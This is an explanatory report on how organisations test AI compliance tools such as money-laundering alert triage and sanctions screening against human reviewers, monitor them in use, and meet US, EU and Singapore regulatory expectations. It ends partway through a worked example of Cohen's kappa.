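# Testing AI compliance tools against human work, monitoring them in use, and keeping people in charge

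## What AI compliance tools do and how they can fail unnoticed

Compliance is the work an organisation does to obey the law and its own rules. Banks look for signs of money laundering in their customers' payments, manufacturers check distributors for bribery risk, and many large employers ask staff to declare conflicts of interest. Much of this work involves reading many records to find the few that matter, and organisations now use software for part of it. An AI compliance tool uses machine learning or a language model to do some of this reading.

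It is hard to tell whether such a tool works, because people examine the cases it flags but rarely the rest. The first example is a single bank alert, because banks have documented more of the practice than most other organisations.

### The path of one alert

Suppose a restaurant owner in the Netherlands pays €12,000 in cash into the business account after a holiday weekend. The bank's monitoring system checks transactions after they have gone through, and one of its rules generates an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. The rule comes from the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an August 2026 white paper that draws on Dutch banks' experience. An alert marks a case for examination and is not an accusation.

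Triage comes next, a quick first look that separates alerts with an obvious explanation from those that need work. The analyst sees that this restaurant usually deposits about €4,000 a week and passes the alert on. An investigator then reads the account history, checks who owns the business, follows the money onward and may contact the customer. If the till records match a street festival that weekend, the investigator closes the alert and writes down why. If the money left the next day for a company with no visible link to restaurants, and the owner cannot explain it, the bank cannot reasonably exclude money laundering. It must then send a suspicious activity report to the financial intelligence unit, the public body that analyses such reports and passes the serious ones to law enforcement. Separately, the bank decides what to do about the customer. (Dutch banks file "unusual" activity reports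 until July 2027, when EU rules change the term. Names and legal thresholds vary between countries.)

AI can enter this path at four points. At the start, a model can give every customer a risk score and generate an alert for each score above a threshold. It can consider the cash deposit and the next-day transfer together, even where neither would break a rule alone.

A model can also sort the alerts that rules produce. The bank trains it on old alerts with known outcomes, and the model estimates how likely each new alert is to be a true hit. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the system closes the alert without an analyst reading it. The only basis for closing it is that similar alerts have seldom led to a report.

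Later in the process, a language model can draft the file by summarising the account history and writing a first version of the investigator's narrative. Lawyers and compliance staff already use AI heavily for this kind of reading. In White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025), 88% of respondents whose organisations used AI in compliance or investigations used it to summarise documents, and 85% used it to review documents in investigations.

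The Dutch Banking Association reports that analysts still take a meaningful part in every decision to file a report, whether a rule or a model raised the alert. Some tools already close apparent false alarms automatically, and staff check a random selection of the closed alerts.

The pressure to automate comes largely from those false alarms. In a survey described by AML Intelligence (2025), more than 70% of institutions had false positive rates above 25%, and nearly a third had rates above 75%. The survey covered more than 250 professionals in banking and insurance, according to RegTech Analyst's *AI takes centre stage in financial crime compliance*. SymphonyAI, which developed the survey, sells software for this work, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the Dutch banks also complain about false alarms from their rules.

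The effect of a tool's mistake depends on which task the tool performs. If it fails to generate an alert or wrongly closes one automatically, no person sees the case. A drafting error does reach a person, but in a fluently written file that may omit the most important fact.

### Other work that organisations give to these tools

Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and payees with government lists of people and companies that nobody may do business with. Spelling variants, transliteration and common surnames make exact matching unreliable, so the software looks for near matches and people clear the false ones. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) also lists identity checks on new customers and real-time fraud detection among the uses of AI in banks.

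Firms that must supervise their staff's communications use similar tools to pick out emails and chats that may show insider dealing, bribery or harassment. These tools have to interpret what people mean, because a joke and an admission can use the same words. Other tools classify staff disclosures, such as gifts and outside jobs, by risk and send them to a reviewer. Chatbots answer employees' questions about policy, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed because the employee who receives it has no reason to complain.

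Companies also screen suppliers. NAVEX's *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026) warns that this screening may rely on outdated information, and that some of the most important records are behind paywalls that an AI agent cannot get past. Tools that collect audit evidence (the logs, approvals and records that show a control operated) have a similar weakness, because a folder can look complete even when the approval in it is from last year.

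### How widely compliance teams use AI

Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) covered 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. More than 83% said their organisation used AI in some form, but about 30% of compliance teams did not yet use it for their own work. Roughly half of the teams had used it for a year or less, and only 5% for more than two years, so few can have watched a tool through several annual cycles of customer behaviour. Only about a quarter of the organisations claimed strong governance of their AI.

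Other surveys give quite different numbers. In a NAVEX survey of nearly 1,200 risk and compliance leaders, only 4% used no AI anywhere in their compliance programme. In 2025, White & Case found that 64% of 265 senior professionals used AI in compliance or investigations. The software company SEON surveyed 1,010 fraud, risk and compliance leaders and found AI in the daily workflows of 98% of organisations, according to Corporate Compliance Insights (2026). By contrast, SAS's *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI but adoption remains slow* called adoption "modest" after a survey of 850 anti-money-laundering specialists.

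Much of the spread in adoption figures comes from differences in the survey questions. In a survey about "any AI", a team that uses a chatbot to write training slides counts as an adopter, though that use has little in common with letting a model close alerts. Companies that sell the tools ran or sponsored several of these surveys.

Figures for particular tasks are more informative. In KPMG's *Feeling the pressure* (2026), half of 725 chief compliance officers at very large companies in eight countries said they used automation or AI for risk assessment, 29% for monitoring transactions, communications and behaviour, 12% against money laundering and 4% for hotlines and investigations. KPMG may be right that the low figures reflect a lack of confidence in AI for sensitive work, but most of the six industries surveyed lie outside banking, so many respondents may have little anti-money-laundering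 work to automate. The question also covered ordinary automation, so these percentages overstate the use of AI. The rate can be much higher among specialists. FinTech Global's *What compliance teams expect from sanctions screening in 2026* (2025) reports that 41% of respondents already use AI or machine learning for screening, based on 149 early responses to a survey by the vendor Alessa.

### Rules, trained models, language models and agents

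Vendors call four kinds of system "AI", and each kind needs different tests, so a buyer should ask early which kind the product uses.

A fixed rule, such as the €10,000 rule, has a written condition. A tester can read it, enter a deposit of €10,001 and confirm that the rule generates an alert. Checking whether the rule covers the risk is harder. A customer who deposits €9,900 three times in a week, a practice known as structuring, never triggers an alert. The Dutch Banking Association therefore asks banks to test even simple rules for effectiveness.

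Trained models take their criteria from data. A supervised model learns from past cases that carry a label, such as whether the bank filed a report. Testers set aside some of those cases before training and measure the model on them afterwards. They must keep all of a customer's transactions together in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model may simply recognise the customer. The labels are a weak point. An internal escalation, a filed report or the closing of a customer's account can each serve as the label, but the Dutch banks regard none of them as a gold standard. An unsupervised model needs no labels and looks for behaviour that is unusual compared with other customers. Unusual behaviour is often innocent, so people have to examine a sample of what the model flags to judge how good it is.

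Language models produce text, so testers need questions with agreed answers and a way of grading replies that are partly right. In *Where in the Loop*, Holmes (2025) reports a trial in which EQS Group, the compliance software company where she works, gave six models 120 compliance tasks. Accuracy was routinely above 90% on clear, rule-based work such as classifying policies. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. These scores are out of date, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and EQS measured a gain of 17 percentage points between older and newer models within nine months. The gap between tasks is the more lasting finding, and it means that a good result on policy classification is weak evidence of how well the same model reads a spreadsheet.

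An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps, such as opening a disclosure, looking up the employee's role, requesting a missing document and routing the case. Testing has to cover these steps as well as the final answer, including which records the agent opened and what it changed. Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors occur independently, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice the errors may not be independent. NAVEX points out that a wrong category at the start of an investigation can affect everything after it, including the follow-up questions. In the EQS trial, models did well at categorising and routing conflict-of-interest disclosures, but worse at working out what further information the reviewer needed.

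Products often combine these types. For example, a rule may raise an alert, a trained model may rank it, and a language model may write it up. Each part then needs its own test, and so does the combination.

### Four outcomes and two measures

Any tool that flags cases can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows a hypothetical month in which a bank's tool scores 10,000 customers, 100 of whom deserve an investigator's attention.

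| | Deserved an alert | Did not deserve an alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool raised an alert | 80 (true positives) | 320 (false positives) | 400 |
| Tool raised no alert | 20 (false negatives) | 9,580 (true negatives) | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved flagging (true positives divided by all flagged cases), or 80 ÷ 400 = 20%. Recall is the share of deserving cases that the tool flagged (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives), or 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. A manager can use precision to judge how much of the analysts' time is wasted and recall to judge how much wrongdoing the tool misses.

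Reducing missed cases usually increases false alarms. If the bank lowers the alert threshold, it will probably catch some of the 20 customers it missed, but its analysts will have many more false alarms to review. Setting the threshold means deciding how much missed crime the bank will tolerate, even if nobody discusses it, so managers should make that decision openly.

Overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a sales presentation, is a poor guide here. The tool in the table classifies 9,660 of 10,000 customers correctly, or 96.6%. A tool that never raised an alert would classify 9,900 correctly and score 99%. "False positive rate" can also mislead because it has two meanings. In banking it commonly means the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, which is 80% here. Statisticians use it for the share of harmless customers who are flagged, which is 3.2% in the same table.

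### Why a missed violation leaves no trace

In live use, the bank can fill in only the top row of the table. Analysts investigate the 400 alerts and learn how many were justified, but nobody investigates the other 9,600 customers, so the bank cannot tell the 20 who deserved attention from the 9,580 who did not. It can therefore calculate precision from its ordinary work but can only estimate recall.

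Suppose the tool deteriorates the next month. There are again 100 customers who deserve attention, but the tool catches only 40 of them and raises 200 alerts in all. Precision is still 20%. The queue is shorter, analysts meet their deadlines and the monthly report looks better than the last one. Now suppose instead that the tool works as well as before but only 50 customers deserve attention. It catches 40 of them and might also raise 200 alerts. Recall is 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, but the alert statistics are identical, so the manager can't tell from them whether the tool is failing or the month was quiet.

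False positives are easy to notice because they take up analysts' time, annoy customers and leave a written explanation in the file. A false negative comes to light only when something outside the tool exposes it, such as a police request, a whistleblower, a supervisor's inspection or a newspaper story, and that may take years or never happen. KPMG describes not knowing about something that should have been reported as the biggest fear in relying on AI.

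Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases can reveal what the tool missed, but the sample has to be large. In the example, one unflagged customer in 480 deserved an alert, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about four times in five, and finding none would be weak evidence that the tool had missed nobody. For this reason, banks often use below-the-line testing, in which analysts examine cases just under the alert threshold, where misses are more likely. This is less useful when a failure gives the guilty customer a very low score, as can happen when a data feed breaks and the cash deposits never reach the model.

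Past records do not fully solve the problem either. A bank can check whether a new model catches the cases it reported in earlier years, but those are only the cases that the old system and its analysts found. Any cases they missed are labelled "harmless" in the data, and a model trained on that data learns to miss them too. Closing alerts automatically can make this worse, because an alert that nobody reads adds no new human judgement to the next round of training.

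Older compliance technology has the same weakness. FinTech Global's *EBA* reported that the European Banking Authority found that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database stemmed from badly implemented compliance technology. That count includes only failures that someone discovered.

### What testing, monitoring and oversight can each find

An organisation has three ways to look for these failures, and supervisors and prosecutors increasingly ask about all of them.

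Testing a tool before relying on it is the best chance to find missed cases, because people can check the cases it did not flag before its mistakes do harm. They can run the tool on past cases, or run it on live cases that the old process still handles and compare the results. Testing can also show that a tool was never good enough, which later monitoring may miss if it only compares the tool's results with its earlier ones. Testing cannot cover changes that have not happened yet, such as a new laundering method or a software update at a payment provider.

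Staff monitor the tool during use to detect those changes. They track the incoming data, the number of alerts and the share that prove justified, and they keep checking samples of the cases the tool did not flag. A sudden drop in alerts from one branch shows staff where to investigate, but not whether customers changed or the tool broke.

Human oversight applies in both periods and depends on people who understand the work and have the authority to overrule or stop the tool. They can notice things nobody thought to measure. Holmes argues for placing them where errors carry the greatest legal or ethical weight, such as final case closures and exceptions in sanctions screening, instead of having them check every output. This is sensible for the cases that reach them, but it doesn't help with customers the tool never flagged. People who see mostly correct answers may also stop questioning them,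 a tendency known as automation bias.

In the restaurant example, testing, monitoring and human judgement could each reveal something different. A test on old cases could show that the triage model closes cash alerts that investigators had once reported. Monitoring could show that such alerts halved in the week the bank changed its deposit machines. Perhaps only an analyst who lives nearby would know that the restaurant was shut for repairs over the holiday weekend.

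## What prosecutors, supervisors and laws expect

A US bank that lets a model close money-laundering alerts has to satisfy bank examiners and, if something goes badly wrong, possibly prosecutors. Most of what US authorities have published about testing such tools is guidance, which is not legally binding. The European Union (EU) has put more of its expectations into binding rules, but the main ones do not apply until 2027.

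### The questions US prosecutors ask

When US prosecutors investigate a company, they consider the quality of its compliance programme, both at the time of the offence and at the time they decide on charges. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they may ask. The answers can affect the form of any prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. The department calls its questions "neither a checklist nor a formula", and a company does not break the law if it cannot answer one. But if it has no test results to show, it may get worse terms when it negotiates over charges.

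One of the department's questions is "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" It gives no method and no pass mark. A company has to measure its own analysts before it can judge a tool. If they find 65% of the cases deserving attention, a tool that finds 80% misses fewer of them, even though 80% may sound poor on its own.

Prosecutors also ask how the company curbs "negative or unintended consequences" of its technology, in its compliance programme as well as its commercial business. If a sanctions screening tool kept stopping payments from customers whose common surname matched one on a list, the bank would need to show that it looked for this pattern and acted on it. Prosecutors ask about reckless or deliberate misuse, including by insiders, and whether controls limit a tool to its intended purpose.

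The department asks how the company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data analytics models. Because the question says "or", a company could report only overall accuracy, which would be a weak answer. Prosecutors may also compare the technology a company uses to find business with what it uses to detect risk, so a bank with sophisticated marketing models and a neglected monitoring system should expect to explain the difference.

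Prosecutors ask whether a company monitors and tests the tools it already uses, and how quickly it can detect and correct decisions by those tools that conflict with its values. For example, if a tool began closing alerts wrongly on 1 March, staff noticed on 20 April and they finished reopening the cases on 4 May, the company took 50 days to detect the fault and another 14 to correct it. It can give those figures only if it kept a record of what the tool closed and when.

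The department accepts that no compliance programme prevents all wrongdoing, and prosecutors may give credit to one that focused on the highest risks even if it missed a crime. If the company found the misconduct itself, they treat that as a strong sign that the programme worked. They also look for earlier chances to catch the misconduct. An alert that a model closed six months before could be one, and the bank would then want a written reason for the threshold it had chosen.

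The September 2024 text is the fifth version and replaced one from March 2023 (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*). It appears to be current. Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program*, published on 23 November 2026, still presents it as the standard prosecutors use and applies it to customs work. Prosecutors of price-fixing and other antitrust crimes have their own version, which follows the same policy (Kowalczyk, Lindsay and Stilson, 2024, *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs*). The questions about AI therefore matter well outside banking.

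Changes in enforcement policy have made early detection of misconduct more valuable. The US Department of Justice adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy in March 2026. The policy gives qualifying companies that report their own misconduct a clear path to avoiding prosecution, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. A company can report only the misconduct it finds, so when its compliance tool misses a case, it loses this option without knowing it.

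### The December 2026 memorandum

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) explains that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" in specified official materials. A company with an ordinary alert-sorting model should therefore assume that the guidance concerns it, even though the term suggests only the most advanced systems.

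Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, testing method or form of record-keeping. Companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what their AI is authorised to do, which tools they use to track its risks and how management learns of incidents. Neither the announcement nor Smalley's report presents the memorandum as a replacement for the 2024 questions.

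The department does not accept technical permissions, or an instruction to the system to "follow the law", as sufficient proof that controls work. A company whose agent handles conflict-of-interest disclosures would therefore need evidence of what the agent did with them, as well as a copy of its instructions. The department also states that unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. So a manager who missed a fault despite regular sampling is in a much better position than one who cancelled the sampling because the samples kept showing faults.

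In a press release, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the memorandum, also encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing", but this is not a requirement.

### What US bank regulators expect of models

Bank regulators go into more technical detail than prosecutors. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Compliance staff usually call it SR 26-2, the number of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may also need it.

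The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This covers a trained model that sorts alerts but excludes simple fixed rules. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used a rule to raise an alert, a trained model to rank it and a language model to write it up, only the ranking step would be covered.

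The guidance describes several kinds of checking for the models it covers. Validation, generally done before first use, tests whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank might let an unvalidated model rank alerts but not close them. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The agencies care more about the rigour of this review than about which part of the organisation the reviewers belong to.

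Banks should check more important models more thoroughly. A model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on it. The agencies regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others, so a large bank would find it hard to classify an alert-closing model as unimportant.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. This is fairly simple for a lending model, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. In money-laundering work, the bank would also have to investigate a sample of customers the model did not flag. The guidance does not state this for money laundering, but it follows from what the method compares.

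Ongoing monitoring then checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it does not, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may refuse to hand over the code, the training data or the method. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the product's design and the data behind it, to have someone validate it, and to keep checking its results. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to fit the product to its business. A vendor's report of tests at other banks can help, but it cannot show how the model performs at a bank with different customers, such as one that serves mostly small exporters.

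SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that banks had based their model testing on for fifteen years. It also replaced a 2021 statement on how SR 11-7 applied to anti-money-laundering systems, but it has no section on anti-money laundering. Internal policies and vendor contracts that promise compliance with SR 11-7 now refer to a withdrawn document.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Skipping a validation would not in itself bring criticism, but if the unvalidated model causes a bank to miss suspicious activity reports that US law requires, examiners can act on the missing reports.

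The guidance does not cover language models and agents, but the agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for them through their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no duties, but it is often an early step towards new guidance. A bank that relies on the April text should check for this request and anything that has followed it. In the meantime, it would be sensible to apply the same kinds of checks to a language model that drafts case files.

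### Pilots that expose gaps in the old system

A bank that tests a new tool beside its old system takes a legal risk, because the new tool may find suspicious customers whom the old system missed for years. A better tool may make the bank's past record look worse, which gives a nervous compliance officer a reason not to run the test.

In December 2018, four US banking regulators and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued the *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. They said that a pilot should not in itself bring supervisory criticism, even if it fails, and that a pilot which exposes gaps in a bank's programme will not necessarily lead to supervisory action. For example, if an AI-based transaction monitoring system finds suspicious activity that a bank's existing process would have missed, the agencies will not automatically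 assume that the existing process is deficient.

"Not necessarily" and "not automatically" mean that examiners can still act in a bad case. The bank must also keep meeting its legal duties during the pilot. Suppose the new tool flags 40 customers the old rules missed, and investigators confirm that 15 of them look like money launderers. The statement gives the bank some protection from criticism for having missed them earlier, but the bank must still report the 15, even though the tool was only on trial.

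The 2018 statement was not among the documents the agencies withdrew in April 2026, which suggests it still stands, although the new guidance does not expressly reaffirm it. It covers anti-money-laundering work at US banks, so a manufacturer that discovers old bribery payments while testing a supplier-screening tool cannot rely on it. The manufacturer would have to seek the Justice Department's credit for finding and reporting misconduct, which depends on the circumstances of the case.

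### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it defines by a list of uses. The list covers some tools that monitor employees, but not most tools that check customers for money laundering. The table shows how common tools would likely be classified under the Act's wording.

| Use of the tool | Likely position under the AI Act |
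|---|---|
| Monitoring customers' payments for money laundering | Not listed as high-risk |
| Screening customers or suppliers against sanctions lists | Not listed as high-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the entry on credit scoring |
| Confirming that a customer's face matches a passport | Excluded from the entry on biometrics |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | Listed as high-risk |
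| Scoring individuals' creditworthiness | Listed as high-risk |

A tool that reads staff messages for signs of insider dealing probably belongs in the employee row. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals, so a tool that scores each trader's conduct could not qualify. How a tool is used matters more than how it is labelled, so a bank's money-laundering score could become part of a high-risk credit system if the bank feeds it into decisions on personal loans. The Act separately prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This could rule out some products for monitoring calls.

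Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

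Neither article requires comparing the tool's performance with that of humans or running it alongside the old process for a time. An organisation could satisfy much of Article 26 on paper with a trained overseer who agrees with every output. But breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so these articles have a force that the American guidance lacks.

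The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows firms to make decisions using automated processes and AI, under certain conditions. The systems may use only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, its checks on who its customers are and what they do. There must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or raise or lower the level of due diligence. The customer can ask for an explanation of a decision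 and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report.

If a model moves a café owner from low to high risk overnight and the bank then demands more documents from her, the bank has increased its due diligence, and Article 76 requires that a person intervened meaningfully in that decision. The article does not list closing an alert without action among the decisions that need such intervention. On its wording, a bank could therefore let a model close thousands of alerts without a person being involved in each one, even though missed crime is most likely to go unnoticed among closed alerts. The rule mainly protects customers from unfair decisions and does less to ensure that the bank catches launderers.

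The regulation also applies to many businesses other than banks, including accountants, estate agents and crypto-asset firms. It does not define what makes human intervention meaningful, but a firm would find it hard to argue that a reviewer who approves 300 decisions an hour is intervening meaningfully. The regulation applies from July 2027, but firms must already comply with the EU's general data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

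### Singapore's broader approach

Financial supervisors elsewhere have been willing to include language models. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines cover generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of model, and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their size and use of AI.

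Under the proposal, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess each one by the harm it could do, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls would cover the whole life of the system, including testing before launch, human oversight, monitoring and change management. The reliance test is useful for compliance tools because the same language model would need only light checks if it suggests wording to an investigator, but much heavier ones if it selects which alerts the investigator sees.

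The authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but the authority can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses that firm's risk. This makes them firmer than SR 26-2, at least on paper. The authority proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines, which may differ in detail from the draft.

### Giving test results legal force

In all these regimes, a good test result helps a company defend its tool, but no legal duty starts or ends because of one. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose to change that for some rules about AI itself. They expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap, and they suggest that lawmakers write certain rules now but include an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays the rules until tools can automate most of the work of complying.

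Their example is an imaginary law against the unauthorised export of AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Companies would need to know whether the law covers their models, which today takes expensive evaluation by human experts. Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system can make this judgement with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. The system would also have to be available to every affected firm on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation and produce a summary that people can review. All the figures are illustrative.

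This could ease disagreement about regulation, because people who fear early regulation would know that its costs were capped, and those who want regulation would already have a law in place. Small firms would benefit most, because they can least afford teams of experts. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that harmful capabilities may arrive before the tools that check for them, leaving the law dormant when people need it. They also accept that regulators may struggle to define and measure how much a tool cuts firms' costs.

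The sample's error limits would need more careful drafting. If "false positive rate" has its statistical meaning and one model in a hundred falls under the law, a tool that just met both limits would produce about one false alarm for every correct one. In the banking sense of the term, 1% is a far stricter limit. The false negative limit is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of covered models, a tester would need to try it on about 300 of them without a single miss. There may be far fewer than 300 models that can help someone engineer a pathogen.

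O'Keefe and Frazier's second suggestion would be easier to apply to other compliance work. Regulators could approve particular tools, and a firm that used one properly might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied unless the authorities produced evidence that it had not. A firm that gave the tool incomplete information or manipulated it would lose this protection. The Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026 offers no such protection, since it neither requires nor endorses any testing method.

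Regulators could test an anti-money-laundering tool against thousands of past reports before approving it, but the test wouldn't show whether the tool catches what those reports missed.

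## Measuring the human work the tool is compared with

The claim that a tool is "as good as our staff" means little until someone has measured the staff's work. Suppose a tool agrees with a bank's analysts on 80% of difficult alerts. If two analysts agree with each other on 95% of the same alerts, the tool is well below their standard. If they agree on only 78%, the tool agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, and the analysts' inconsistency is itself a concern for the bank.

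A human baseline, which US prosecutors now ask about, covers how often reviewers give the same answer on the same case (consistency) and how often their answers are right (accuracy). Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and good answer keys are scarce in compliance.

### Why past decisions are a poor answer key

The easiest answer key to obtain is a bank's archive, which may hold tens of thousands of old alerts with recorded outcomes. Matching a recorded outcome doesn't prove the tool right, because a suspicious activity report records only that the bank could not reasonably exclude money laundering on the day it filed. If a café owner could not explain a large deposit, reporting her was correct even if she was innocent. Similarly, an analyst who closed an alert because a launderer produced convincing forged invoices may have done nothing wrong.

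Before building a key, the tester therefore has to decide what it should record. Experienced people can judge whether a competent analyst should have escalated an alert, given the information available at the time, but usually no one can determine whether the customer was laundering money.

The Dutch Banking Association regards no type of label as a gold standard. It warns that labels do not necessarily become more accurate as a case moves from internal flag to filed report to closed account. A bank might, for instance, close an account because the customer stopped answering letters. The association also says that analysts often give sampled cases a quicker review, sometimes without contacting the customer. A finding of "no concern" from such a review is weaker evidence than the same finding from a full investigation, but an answer key that mixes the two gives them equal weight.

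Errors in the answer key distort the results. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect tool scores 95%. A tool that has learned to copy the analysts' mistakes can score higher than one that corrects them.

Some testers use public lists instead of their own archives. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tests a system that searches the web for news linking a person to crime. It uses politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions), people on regulators' watch lists, sanctioned people, and "clean" names from academic sources. These labels are easy to get and do not depend on any bank's analysts. However, a minister can be on a list without any bad press, and telling a sanctioned person from a clean name is easier than much of an analyst's work. A better test would include harder cases, such as a shopkeeper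 who shares a name with a convicted fraudster.

### Building a test set

Having people judge a set of cases again under controlled conditions gives a more reliable answer key. The set should include a random sample of ordinary work, including customers the old system never flagged, plus rare and difficult cases that the sample would probably miss. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police forces, recommends covering the range of subjects and difficulty the tool will meet. It also tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. Some cases should have missing or conflicting documents. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes such a test, which checks whether a language model states that a fact is unknown or invents it.

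Adding difficult cases to the test set changes the tool's measured precision. The tool in the earlier table caught 80% of deserving customers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, for a precision of 20%. On a test set of 200 deserving and 200 harmless customers, the same tool would catch 160 and wrongly flag about six, for a precision of 96%. The tester should record how each case got into the set and report results for the random sample separately.

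Two reviewers then decide every case independently. They should be people who routinely do this work, and they should follow the same written instructions and see neither the old decision nor the tool's answer. If the reviewers can look up a company's website and the tool sees only the case file, part of any difference in their results comes from the website. Reviewers who know they are being measured may also take more care than usual, so it is worth comparing their time per case with their normal pace.

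*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, lists what testers should disclose about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A compliance team could adopt the list almost unchanged. Without these details, someone who reads that "our analysts scored 74%" can't tell whether the analysts were a typical team or two volunteers from the head office.

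The tester should calculate agreement before the reviewers discuss anything, and on every case that both of them judged. Otherwise, comparisons between projects can mislead. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports agreement between annotators who labelled attack techniques in two datasets of cybersecurity reports. One figure was calculated before any discussion and covered everything that two annotators had labelled, while the other covered only cases difficult enough to need adjudication. Because those cases were harder, a lower figure on the second dataset would not show that its annotators were worse.

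Senior reviewers then adjudicate the cases on which the two reviewers differed, without knowing who gave which answer. When the tool's answers are ready, the adjudicators should assess them without knowing which are the tool's. For written work, the College of Policing suggests giving the same material to the tool and to someone who does the task as part of their job, then showing both versions to an expert in random order. Removing formatting helps, because polished headings can reveal which version a language model wrote.

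Adjudicators should also check some cases on which both reviewers agreed, because reviewers with the same training may have learned to dismiss the same warning sign.

The organisation should keep some of the test cases away from the vendor, because a vendor that has seen them can tune its product to them, deliberately or not. It should treat any cases run on the vendor's servers as used, since the vendor has received them. The vendor may later replace the language model inside its product, and the organisation can then use the unused cases to test it again. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* notes that customers may learn of such a change only if their contract requires the vendor to disclose it.

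### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 alerts. Each escalates 50, and 30 of those are the same alerts.

| | Reviewer B escalates | Reviewer B closes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A escalates | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer A closes | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

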